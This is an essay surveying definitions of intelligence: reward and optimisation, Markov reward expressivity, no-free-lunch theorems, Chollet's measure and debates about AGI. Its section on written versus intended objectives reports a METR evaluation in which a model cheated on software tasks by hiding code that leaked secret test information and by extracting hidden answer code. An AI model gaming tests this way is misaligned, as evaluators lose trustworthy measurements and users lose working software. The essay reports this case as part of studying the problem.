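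The usual way to combine several aims into one number is to add them with weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes using this method to train AI systems that answer questions by searching for documents. Each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1 for the answer, plus 0.25 times a score between 0 and 1 for progress in finding the right documents. A perfect answer therefore always gets a higher total than a worthless one. But an answer that scores 0.6 with no search progress totals 0.6, while one that scores 0.5 with full progress totals 0.75, so the worse answer ranks higher. To choose the weight, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved attempts and checked how often each value reversed the order given by the answer scores alone.

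Maximising a weighted sum of goals can never select some compromises, whatever the weights are. Suppose a town scores three plans for a site on housing and green space. The first plan scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If housing has a weight of *w* and green space has a weight of 1 − *w*, the plans' totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the third plan never wins, even if the residents prefer it.

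Scoring each plan by the lower of its two numbers would select the third plan, which would score 4 while the other two would score 0. That score is still a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against other ways of combining the two numbers into one. Reinforcement learning, however, adds up rewards over time. If the housing and green-space points arrived at different steps, the reward at a late step would have to depend on what the agent had already collected to match this score.

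A strict order of priority is harder to reduce to one number. Suppose a taxi company wants the least possible harm to passengers, and cares about speed only when two policies are equally safe. If harm comes in whole units and no trip lasts 1,000 minutes, the company can count each unit of harm as 1,000 minutes of travel and minimise the total. If harm can take any value in a range, no single number will work. At each level of harm, a fast trip must score higher than a slow one, which leaves a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But a continuous range has more levels than there are fractions, so no such scores exist.

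Vamplew and colleagues also point out that priorities change. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and 3 units of energy, and another takes 30 minutes and 1 unit. If a unit of energy counts as 10 minutes, the totals are 50 and 40, and the second route is better. If energy later matters less and a unit counts as 2 minutes, the totals are 26 and 32, and the first is better. An agent that recorded time and energy separately can switch routes at once, while one that recorded only the totals of 50 and 40 has to learn new ones.

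Vamplew and colleagues' biological evidence is less convincing as an argument against scalar reward. Animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and company. One region of the human brain may represent the value of different things on a common scale, but those values depend on context, and food is worth more to a hungry animal. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single objective can account for this. But a single reward function can take the state of the body into account. It could give a hungry animal 5 points for a meal and a full one 1 point. The biology is better evidence that brains use several signals than it is that one number could not describe what animals do.

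An agent that represents its goals as a list of numbers still needs a rule for comparing one list with another before it can choose an action. That rule usually amounts to giving each list a single score, unless it is something like a strict priority among the numbers or leaves some lists unranked. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether one number can rank the final outcomes than about whether that number can be a sum of rewards given at each step.

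### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, not on anything that happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who can convey a task to a learner only through rewards. They prove that no Markov reward can convey some tasks.

Their central case is an "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between the kitchen and the bathroom regardless of its actions, and uses a red or a blue cloth in each. For hygiene, it must use a different cloth in each room, but either arrangement will do. Let K(red) be the reward for using the red cloth in the kitchen, B(blue) the reward for using the blue cloth in the bathroom, and so on.

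| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | K(red) + B(blue) |
| blue | red | yes | K(blue) + B(red) |
| red | red | no | K(red) + B(red) |
| blue | blue | no | K(blue) + B(blue) |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to K(red) + K(blue) + B(red) + B(blue), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be strictly better than both unacceptable ones, because their total would then be larger. Discounting doesn't change this, since it multiplies every bathroom reward by the same factor. If Alice makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four policies tie.

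How much this matters depends on what Alice needs. She could give 1 point for using the red cloth in the kitchen and 1 for using the blue cloth in the bathroom. The four policies in the table would then earn 2, 0, 1 and 1 points per round, and a robot that maximised its reward would clean hygienically. But the other hygienic policy, which swaps the colours, would earn the lowest score, so a robot that learned imperfectly might settle on using one cloth everywhere and score better than a robot that had found that policy.

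Abel and colleagues also tested randomly generated tasks, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm can efficiently find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them, so the reward's designer may need to know in advance where the agent will work.

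Alice can solve the robot's problem by having it remember which cloth it used last. That cloth becomes part of the situation, and she gives 1 point whenever the next cloth is different. Alternatively, she can use two rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that never act at random, some list of Markov rewards characterises that set. For the robot, one reward could count uses of the red cloth and the other uses of the blue one. The hygienic policies then score 1 and 1 per round, while the others score 2 and 0 or 0 and 2, so Alice can ask for at least 1 of each. If she added the two counts, all four policies would tie again.

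### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends on what he meant by "goals and purposes". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make one meaning precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences between histories of observations and actions. Because the world involves chance, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another. Bowling and colleagues then ask which conditions, or axioms, the preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to represent them.

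The first four axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference between A and B doesn't change when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
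- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if we can assign each history a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery of any two is always the one with the higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility at that step. If the utility of a history goes from 0 to 2, then 5, then 4, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final utility, 4. But these rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute them.

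For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, about time. Let *t* be a single step, and let *t*·A be the future A with that step placed in front of it. In terms of utility *u*, the axiom is that

*u*(*t*·A) − *u*(*t*·B) = γ(*t*) [*u*(A) − *u*(B)],

where γ(*t*) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* such that *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*) for every history *h*. In words, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

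The robot example violates the fifth axiom because the better cloth for the bathroom, red or blue, is whichever one the robot didn't use in the kitchen. The choice in the kitchen therefore reverses the ranking of the two possible futures, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can do.

Abel and colleagues give a second counterexample, in which Alice wants Bob to act in a certain way in a situation that never arises. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case before introducing their axioms, by treating policies that lead to the same histories as equally good. This restricts what counts as a goal, because someone may care whether a guard would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one.

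### Which axioms people dispute

A person choosing between a career as a nurse and one as a musician may find neither better without rating them equally. If they did rate them equally, an extra £10 a month for nurses would lead them to choose nursing, and for many people it wouldn't. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that being indifferent differs from having no preference, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether anyone can compare virtues such as justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose values are all comparable on a common scale.

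Someone who can't rank two careers will still pick one. They might choose nursing over music one day and music over better-paid nursing another, and neither choice would show that they thought the chosen career was better. This weakens the defence of completeness on the grounds that people have to act, so their choices reveal a ranking.

Independence is attractive in simple cases. Suppose one coin gives you an apple on heads, another gives you a banana on heads, and both give you chocolate on tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should want the first coin, since tails gives you chocolate either way. But suppose a parent has one sweet and two children, and doesn't mind which child gets it. Independence implies that the parent should be indifferent between giving it to the older child and tossing a coin for it. Many parents would rather toss the coin, because it is fair.

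Goals with limits break the axiom too. In an example similar to those Bowling and colleagues discuss, a taxi company wants to maximise profit while keeping the average wait to at most 10 minutes. Plan A makes 5 units of profit with an average wait of 10 minutes. Plan B makes 8 units but has an average wait of 12 minutes, so the company chooses A. Now suppose the company will use its chosen plan on only half its days, and on the other days a plan with no profit and a 6-minute wait. It would then average 2.5 units of profit and an 8-minute wait with A, or 4 units and a 9-minute wait with B. Both options now meet the limit, so the company should choose B.

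The axiom about time rules out any preference for variety or for keeping promises, unless the description of the present includes the relevant part of the past. Bowling and colleagues also relate the axiom to caution. In their example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is the average total minus three times the variance, a measure of how much the total varies. If it always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2 and the objective is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it received by chance, the total is always 1 and the objective is 1. The second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember the first result.

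Adding memory to the situation lets a Markov reward select the right policy here, as it did with the cloths. But the cautious objective also breaks independence, which memory can't fix. A guaranteed total of 0 scores 0, a guaranteed total of 2 scores 2, and an even chance of either scores −2, which is worse than both. Completeness and independence are the more serious points of dispute because they concern what people value rather than what an agent can remember.

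Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence that people are irrational by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour that pursues it. A person can want the shortest route home and still take a wrong turning. This is a good reply to evidence about mistakes, but the undecided careerist and the fair-minded parent aren't obviously making mistakes. A defender of the axioms can instead describe the outcomes in more detail. "The older child got the sweet after a fair toss" is a different history from "the older child got it because the parent chose", so the parent's preference no longer conflicts with the independence axiom. But if a defender may always redescribe the outcomes after seeing the preference, the axioms don't rule out any preferences.

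### Whether "it maximises something" has any content

The triviality objection is that calling a system a maximiser is uninformative, because any behaviour maximises some objective. Silver and colleagues concede that one can choose a reward to induce any behaviour, for example by rewarding every grammatical sentence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls their thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that they support it by repeating that the observed solutions are consistent with it.

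The objection weakens as the function becomes more restricted, as the cleaning robot shows. Its four policies form 15 non-empty sets. In both the kitchen and the bathroom, a Markov reward can make red best, blue best, or both equally good, so only nine of the 15 sets can be the set of optimal policies. But each single policy is the only optimal one under some Markov reward, so an observer who sees one robot follow one policy can always find a reward that fits.

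To make a testable claim, the observer has to keep the reward fixed and change the circumstances. If a squirrel maximises relief from hunger, it should stop gathering nuts when it is full. If it keeps gathering them, the observer can suggest that it is avoiding hunger next winter, in which case it should stop burying nuts where they always disappear. If it still buries them there, and the observer adds a reward for burying nuts, the observer is merely restating what the squirrel did.

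Silver and colleagues intend their claim to be testable. They propose that agents develop abilities nobody rewarded directly, as AlphaZero did with its openings, and that this happens in many environments with many different rewards. If complex environments and simple rewards repeatedly produced agents with only narrow tricks, that would count against the claim. But they don't specify how complex the environment or how capable the learner must be, so someone could always defend the claim by blaming failures on a poor environment or a weak learner.

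### Written and intended objectives

A precise objective may still not be what its author wanted. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose an hour of study raises both a student's knowledge and their exam mark by 1 point, so the mark ranks students perfectly by knowledge. Then someone leaks the answers, and an hour spent memorising them raises the mark by 3 points but adds no knowledge. A student with 10 hours can now get 30 marks without learning anything. The mark was reliable only while students had no faster way to raise it than studying, and a more capable maximiser is more likely to find a faster way.

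Rewarding the robot vacuum cleaner for each gram of dust has the same flaw, because the robot can repeatedly tip out its dust and collect it again. As with the farmer who needed shade rather than area, checking Hadamard's conditions wouldn't reveal the mistake. A better objective would have to assign a value to everything the owner cares about, and Abel and colleagues quote a remark about how hard it is to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

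Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate objectives would make such mistakes easier to find. Their agent would work out good policies for many trade-offs between the objectives, and people would choose among those policies, review the results and revise the objectives. If a parrot flew into an automated factory and the system had never weighed an animal's safety against production, it could detect its uncertainty and refer the decision to a person or shut down. Separate objectives should help when the designers have listed the right aims but weighted them badly. They help less when a measure is open to abuse, since a cleaning robot with separate scores for dust, noise and energy could still tip out its dust.

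A recent evaluation shows how much the gap between the written and the intended objective can matter. The nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In some intermediate submissions it hid code that revealed information about the task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

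Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven full-time working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

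The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, but its score changed by a factor of more than 20 because METR changed what counted as doing the task. METR's usual rule is the natural one for anybody who wants working software, but the tasks' automatic tests didn't include it, and people had to decide which attempts broke it. Finding hidden source code also takes skill, so the lowest figure isn't a pure measure of ability either. If "more intelligent" means "scores higher", someone has to decide what counts towards the score before anyone can use the definition, and here that decision changed the score more than most differences between models would.

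METR's result shows that a capable system can find unintended ways to satisfy a written test. It doesn't show that training on rewards causes cheating. METR doesn't claim this, and it thinks its own prompts and the wording of the tasks may affect how often models cheat.

### What training on rewards has achieved

Reward training has nevertheless worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had further trained one of its language models with rewards for correct final answers and for using the required format. During this training, the success rate of the model, called R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a set of American mathematics competition problems. DeepSeek did not reward particular methods of reasoning, but the model began to write longer solutions and check its own work, much as AlphaZero developed openings without a reward for them.

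Programming has seen similar gains. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its reward-trained model o3 had a rating of 2,724 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, against 808 for the earlier GPT-4o. That comparison is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's because the two models also differed in other ways.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check a final answer or run a program against tests, so the written objective stays fairly close to the intended one. METR's results show that the two can still differ in programming. No such test exists for wise advice or a good joke, so the designer has to rely on people's judgements or on another model's imitation of them.

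These results are strong evidence that optimisation can produce intelligent abilities, but weaker evidence that *reward* is enough. AlphaZero started from random play and the rules of the game, whereas R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned to predict a vast amount of human text. Prediction is also an optimisation problem, but with a different objective. Silver and colleagues doubted that imitating people could be enough for general intelligence, since it might be limited to what people already do. Yet much of the ability that rewards improved in R1-Zero came from imitation.

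The training can also be called optimisation without making the claim trivial, because the engineers fixed the objective before they saw the result. But the trained system may fall short of the best score, or it may do well on the training tasks for reasons that lead it away from the objective on new ones. An objective can explain why an ability developed, as with the crocodiles and the logs, without explaining how the system uses it.

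The success of reward training doesn't support the claim that intelligence *is* optimisation, because it doesn't show that intelligence must have a single objective or that only reward training could produce it. Vamplew and colleagues describe natural selection as a process with one objective, reproductive success. But the animals it has produced seek food, water, sex and company, and most of them don't know that these contribute to reproductive success.

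## The range of tasks: whether intelligence can be general

An objective scores an agent on one task at a time. To call an agent intelligent in general, someone has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. Legg and Hutter's weights favour simple environments. If every possible problem had the same weight, no way of learning would be better than any other. Computer scientists proved this in the 1990s, and they still disagree about how much the result limits intelligence.

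### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known version of the result in 1996. A small case can be proved by counting. Suppose a learner has to work out which of three kinds of mushroom are edible. Each kind either is or isn't, so there are eight possibilities. The learner finds out that the first kind is edible and the second is not. Two possibilities remain, one where the third kind is edible and one where it isn't, so any guess is right in exactly one of them. The same is true for any other pair of observations, so across all eight possibilities every learner averages 50% on the third kind.

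*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general count of the functions that fit a learner's data. If there are *n* inputs and *k* possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of *m* inputs, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit those labels. For any input the learner hasn't seen, each label is correct in exactly 1/*k* of these functions.

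The theorem also covers predictions made one after another. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. For any rule, each pattern of right and wrong guesses comes from exactly one history. So every rule, including one that expects each day to be the opposite of the day before, is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history.

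Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms "are equivalent, on average". Cross-validation is a standard method that tests several learning algorithms on examples held back from training and keeps the one that does best. By Wolpert's reasoning, this is no more justified than keeping the one that does worst.

This result depends on giving every possibility equal weight in the average. Suppose instead that the three mushrooms are probably all alike, with a weight of 30% on all three being edible, 30% on all three being inedible, and the remaining 40% split equally among the other six possibilities. A learner who finds that the first two are edible and guesses that the third is too will then be right about 82% of the time.

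Equal weights are a strong assumption, because they treat the labels as independent coin tosses. If there were 1,000 kinds of mushroom and the first 999 were edible, the chance that the last was edible would still be 50%. Wolpert replied that unequal weights could favour one algorithm as easily as another, so across all possible weightings the algorithms are again equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the assumption one level up, because it gives equal weight to every weighting. They argue that Wolpert has to justify equal weights, and he has not done so.

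A weaker result holds without any weights. For any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well, so no rule is best everywhere. For example, a learner that always guesses that the third mushroom is edible fails whenever the mushroom is poisonous, while a learner that always guesses that it is poisonous succeeds.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies when a learner tries to work out from past problems which weights to use. If each new forest poses its own mushroom problem, and the learner has been told the full answers for 500 forests, all eight answers for the next forest are still possible, and each fits equally many continuations of the series.

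Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature has an inborn rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and each day it survives only if its output equals its input. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. Some survivors repeat the input. Others compute *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) and keep the remainder after division by 19, which is right on all three days but gives 9 when the input is 0. If the original population has every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 lives through a fourth day with a new input, the same rate as if there had been no selection. They suggest that real evolution had a better start, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

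### Why learning works anyway

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real data look nothing like the data the theorem averages over. The theorem gives all possible datasets equal weight, and almost all of them are incompressible. At most one string of bits in 512 can be compressed by ten or more bits, while real data can often be compressed by far more.

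To show this for labels as well as raw data, they trained neural networks to predict the labels in collections of images and tables, then used the networks to compress those labels. They counted both the size of the network and the information needed to correct its mistakes. For the image collections and most of the tables, the total was much shorter than the plain list of labels. Labels drawn uniformly at random would almost never compress this much.

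A harder test was whether assumptions made for one kind of data would help with another. Convolutional networks are designed for pictures and exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels are usually related. Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables about matters such as airline delays and clicks on web links, with each column turned into a pixel, so that being neighbours meant nothing. The networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound that uses only the training error and the compressed size of the network accounted for most of their performance, which suggests that a preference for simple rules was doing the work. (How far neural networks have such a preference before training is a separate matter.)

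A single learner can also adapt to the amount of data. The usual advice is to fit a simple curve to a few points and a complicated one to many. Goldblum and colleagues fitted one very flexible curve with a penalty on its more complicated terms, a form of the regularisation that vision researchers used. It did at least as well as the simple curve when there were few points and at least as well as the complicated one when there were many.

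Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build learners. Their evidence is strong against the idea that each practical problem needs its own specially designed learner. It is weaker as evidence about problems in general, because people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. A preference for simplicity is also not always enough. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind current language models, fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure. What counts as simple also varies. Rounding a number down to the nearest ten is simple for a person, but a learner that prefers low powers of *x* will handle it very badly.

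Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every rule from data to predictions needs a bias, but deny that this undermines standard algorithms. Many of these algorithms take data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules the user thinks worth considering. The simplest picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. With 10,000 independently drawn examples, its expected error rate on new examples is at most about 1.9 percentage points above the best candidate's if there are 1,000 candidates, and at most about 2.6 points above if there are a million. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors comes equally close to the worst one. Picking the candidate with the fewest errors is therefore better justified, whatever the world is like, as long as new examples come from the same source as the training data.

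That guarantee is relative to the model, so if every candidate in the model is wrong half the time, even the best is useless. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction for the preference for simplicity, which can be justified relative to a model, although no model has an absolute justification. In practice, users defend a model with knowledge of the subject, for example that related mushrooms tend to share their poisons. That knowledge needs justification too, as does whatever supports it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this regress ends in the problem of induction, David Hume's question of why the past should be a guide to the future. They also concede that their distinction is harder to apply to deep neural networks, where it is unclear which part is the algorithm and which is the model.

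Ebtekar and colleagues, who include AIXI's inventor, try to choose the bias in a more principled way. They favour whatever is easy to specify using the information a learner already has, rather than whatever is simple in absolute terms. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody who has memorised the play needs only its title to specify it. They prove that when Solomonoff's method of prediction runs on a machine with access to everything the learner knows, a rival can outperform it only to the extent that the rival's program already contains further information about the data. For example, a program could predict next year's football results perfectly only if it somehow already contained them.

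This is a better answer than choosing a machine arbitrarily, though no computer can run the method exactly. Its guarantee covers only prediction, so it wouldn't help the robot that never leaves the kitchen. Two learners who know different things will also have different biases, and both biases will be correct by this standard.

None of the replies removes the need to choose a range of problems. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, describe the choice as a dilemma. A learner that assumes more about its world can learn there more efficiently, but its assumptions hold in fewer worlds and one of them is more likely to be false.

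### Chollet's definition

Even if a learner's performance is always relative to a range of tasks, one can still define intelligence by specifying the range. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, did this in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguishes skill, being good at a particular task, from intelligence, the ability to acquire new skills. A system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skill over a specified scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Chollet calls the knowledge a system starts with its "priors", a broader use of the word than its use for weights on environments.

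Suppose two programs win 90% of their games against the same opponent, but one needed 10,000 practice games and the other 100. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same knowledge, the second is more intelligent. If its programmer had given it a library of good opening moves, its advantage might come from the programmer's knowledge. Similarly, a chess program's skill may come from its designers and from fast search, which explains why chess computers came to seem less intelligent than people had expected.

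The definition leaves the scope of tasks open. Suppose Ann typically learns a board game in 10 hours and a language in 300, while Bea needs 30 hours for a game and 200 for a language. Ann is more intelligent if the scope is games, but Bea is if the scope is languages. Chollet is interested in humanlike intelligence and recommends comparing machines with people, so human abilities largely determine his scope. He accepts that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense.

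His benchmark, ARC-AGI, shows what fixing a scope involves. Each task in the original version has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as reflecting it or changing one colour to another, and apply that rule to a new grid. Chollet limited the rules to "core knowledge", basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes that he expects people to share. Pfister and Jud point out that his list of these ideas is incomplete. It omits, for example, the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", which some tasks need.

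They also object that the tasks are all of one kind. A solver can combine operations from a small stock and check each combination against the example grids before answering. They argue that OpenAI's model o3 did this on a large scale in 2024, when it scored 87.5% at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. But someone choosing a career or a treatment usually can't test the options first. Chollet himself had said that the benchmark was not a decisive test of general intelligence, and the later ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments.

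Pfister and Jud propose that an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, with less knowledge. This is a reasonable summary of what people mean by "general". But they leave how to compare the diversity of two sets of worlds to further research. Without a way to do this, a hundred board games could count as a hundred worlds or as small variations on one.

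### Majumdar's theorems

In *The Relativity of AGI*, the computer scientist Angshul Majumdar (2026) tries to prove that the need for a range of tasks makes most claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningless. Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. An agent has AGI relative to these if it meets nine conditions. To meet the breadth condition, it must reach a set score on a large enough proportion of tasks drawn from the distribution. Other conditions cover learning, transfer from old tasks to new ones, robustness, the use of tools and knowing when it is likely to fail.

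His first theorem is that an agent can have AGI under one distribution of tasks and lack it under another. To prove this, he takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the probability on each in turn. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition, which makes AGI depend on a distribution, but it is still a fair objection to anyone who calls a system "generally intelligent" without specifying the distribution.

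Majumdar's argument about fragility is more substantive. He calls a set of tasks a cliff set if the agent scores below the required level on them and a small change in the task distribution can make them more common. He concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop an agent from qualifying as AGI, and that this will also be true of larger systems.

A delivery robot that fails only in snow is a counterexample to that conclusion. Suppose it snows on 5% of days and the company tolerates failure on up to 10% of all days. Majumdar measures the change between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tasks. By that measure, a change of 1% can raise the robot's failure rate to 6% at most, so the robot still meets the standard. Only a change of more than 5% can make it fall short. Majumdar's own proof assumes a change larger than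 the tolerated failure rate, so it doesn't support the claim that the change can be "arbitrarily small", which is true only for an agent already at the limit. His robustness theorem has a similar flaw, since its proof works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

Real changes can be large, though. If the company moves its robot to a city where it snows on 30% of days, the robot will fail the standard, however well it did before. It is therefore useful to find out where a system fails and how common those cases will be in its new surroundings.

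Majumdar also uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 to argue that no computer program can certify AGI. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program behaves intelligently. We could then change an intelligent program so that it first runs some other program, *P*, and starts work only when *P* stops. The combined program is intelligent if *P* stops and does nothing otherwise, so the checker could determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible. Rice's theorem rules out such a checker for every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

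The theorem probably does not apply to Majumdar's agents, because he gives them fixed budgets. If each delivery has a time limit of an hour, an agent that is still running *P* after an hour has failed, whether or not *P* would have stopped later, so the tester only has to wait an hour. Even with infinitely many tasks, a tester who knew their probabilities could in principle run enough of them to cover 99.9% of the total probability. That would show whether the agent passes, unless it was very close to the pass mark.

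Even if the theorem applied, it would rule out only a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. We could still often get good evidence about a particular one. Nobody can write a program that determines, for every program, whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and then ends will stop. Similarly, if the robot completes 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen deliveries, its true success rate under those conditions is very likely between 93% and 97%, which is above the required 90%.

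Another of Majumdar's theorems supports this kind of evidence. If an agent is tested on the same tasks it practised on, the expected gap between its score on those tasks and its score on new ones is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *I* measures how much the trained agent depends on which tasks it practised on. With *I* at 5, the bound is 10 percentage points for 1,000 tasks and 5 percentage points for 4,000.

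Majumdar concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a category error, and that a system can't improve itself by a method that requires it to certify its own general intelligence. The first conclusion doesn't apply to a forecast that specifies the tasks, pass mark and budget. The second rules out only methods that need a perfect certificate. A system could instead test a new version of itself on a sample of tasks and keep the new version if it did better, accepting some risk of error.

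### LeCun and Hassabis

Two AI researchers argued over the same issue in public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, saying that humans play it worse than computers because humans can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

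Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he held that the brain's design is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was remarkable that people had invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

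LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, and argue that even if it is, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

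Both sides accept that computers beat people at chess, that people can learn a great variety of things, and that no finite system is best at everything. They disagree about what "general" should mean. LeCun thinks it would have to mean something close to "able to do anything", which no system is. Hassabis uses it to mean "able in principle to learn anything", which he thinks describes people and some AI systems.

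Neither use is very informative. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet if time and memory are unlimited. A short program that tried every possible program in turn, running each for longer and longer, would eventually find one that fits any finite set of examples from a computable rule, and nobody would call it intelligent. People don't apply LeCun's standard to anything else they call general. A general store doesn't sell everything, but it has a wider range than a bakery. Similarly, a person who can play chess, cook and speak French has more general abilities than Deep Blue, over any reasonable range of human activities.

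Some of the dispute is factual. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. Nobody evolved to do calculus or design aircraft, so Hassabis's examples count against this claim unless the range is stretched to include them, in which case it is hard to say what could refute the claim.

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that specialised systems will beat general ones, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would follow if every task had to be learned separately, but a child who learns column addition can add infinitely many pairs of numbers, and the convolutional networks that predicted airline delays show that some assumptions are useful for tasks very different from those they were designed for. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite in support,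 can't establish how much real tasks have in common. Their better evidence is that training one network on several tasks sometimes makes it worse at each, and that AlphaFold, a system built only to predict the shapes of proteins, greatly improved on earlier systems. They allow that a broad system could match such specialists if it had specialised parts inside it, so the disagreement between the two camps here may be about engineering.

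In place of AGI, they propose the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to surpass humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast the system picks up new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of human performance as the benchmark. Their measure is less careful than his because it uses speed alone, which would favour a system that already knew most of the answers. To correct for this, Chollet takes prior knowledge and experience into account.

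The definition includes the word "useful" to exclude infinitely many pointless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful". They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and leave the choice to others. That choice could change which system counts as more intelligent. For example, a system that quickly learns to trade shares and one that quickly learns to care for the sick would rank differently under the two standards.

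## Starting points: what learned systems inherit from design and chance

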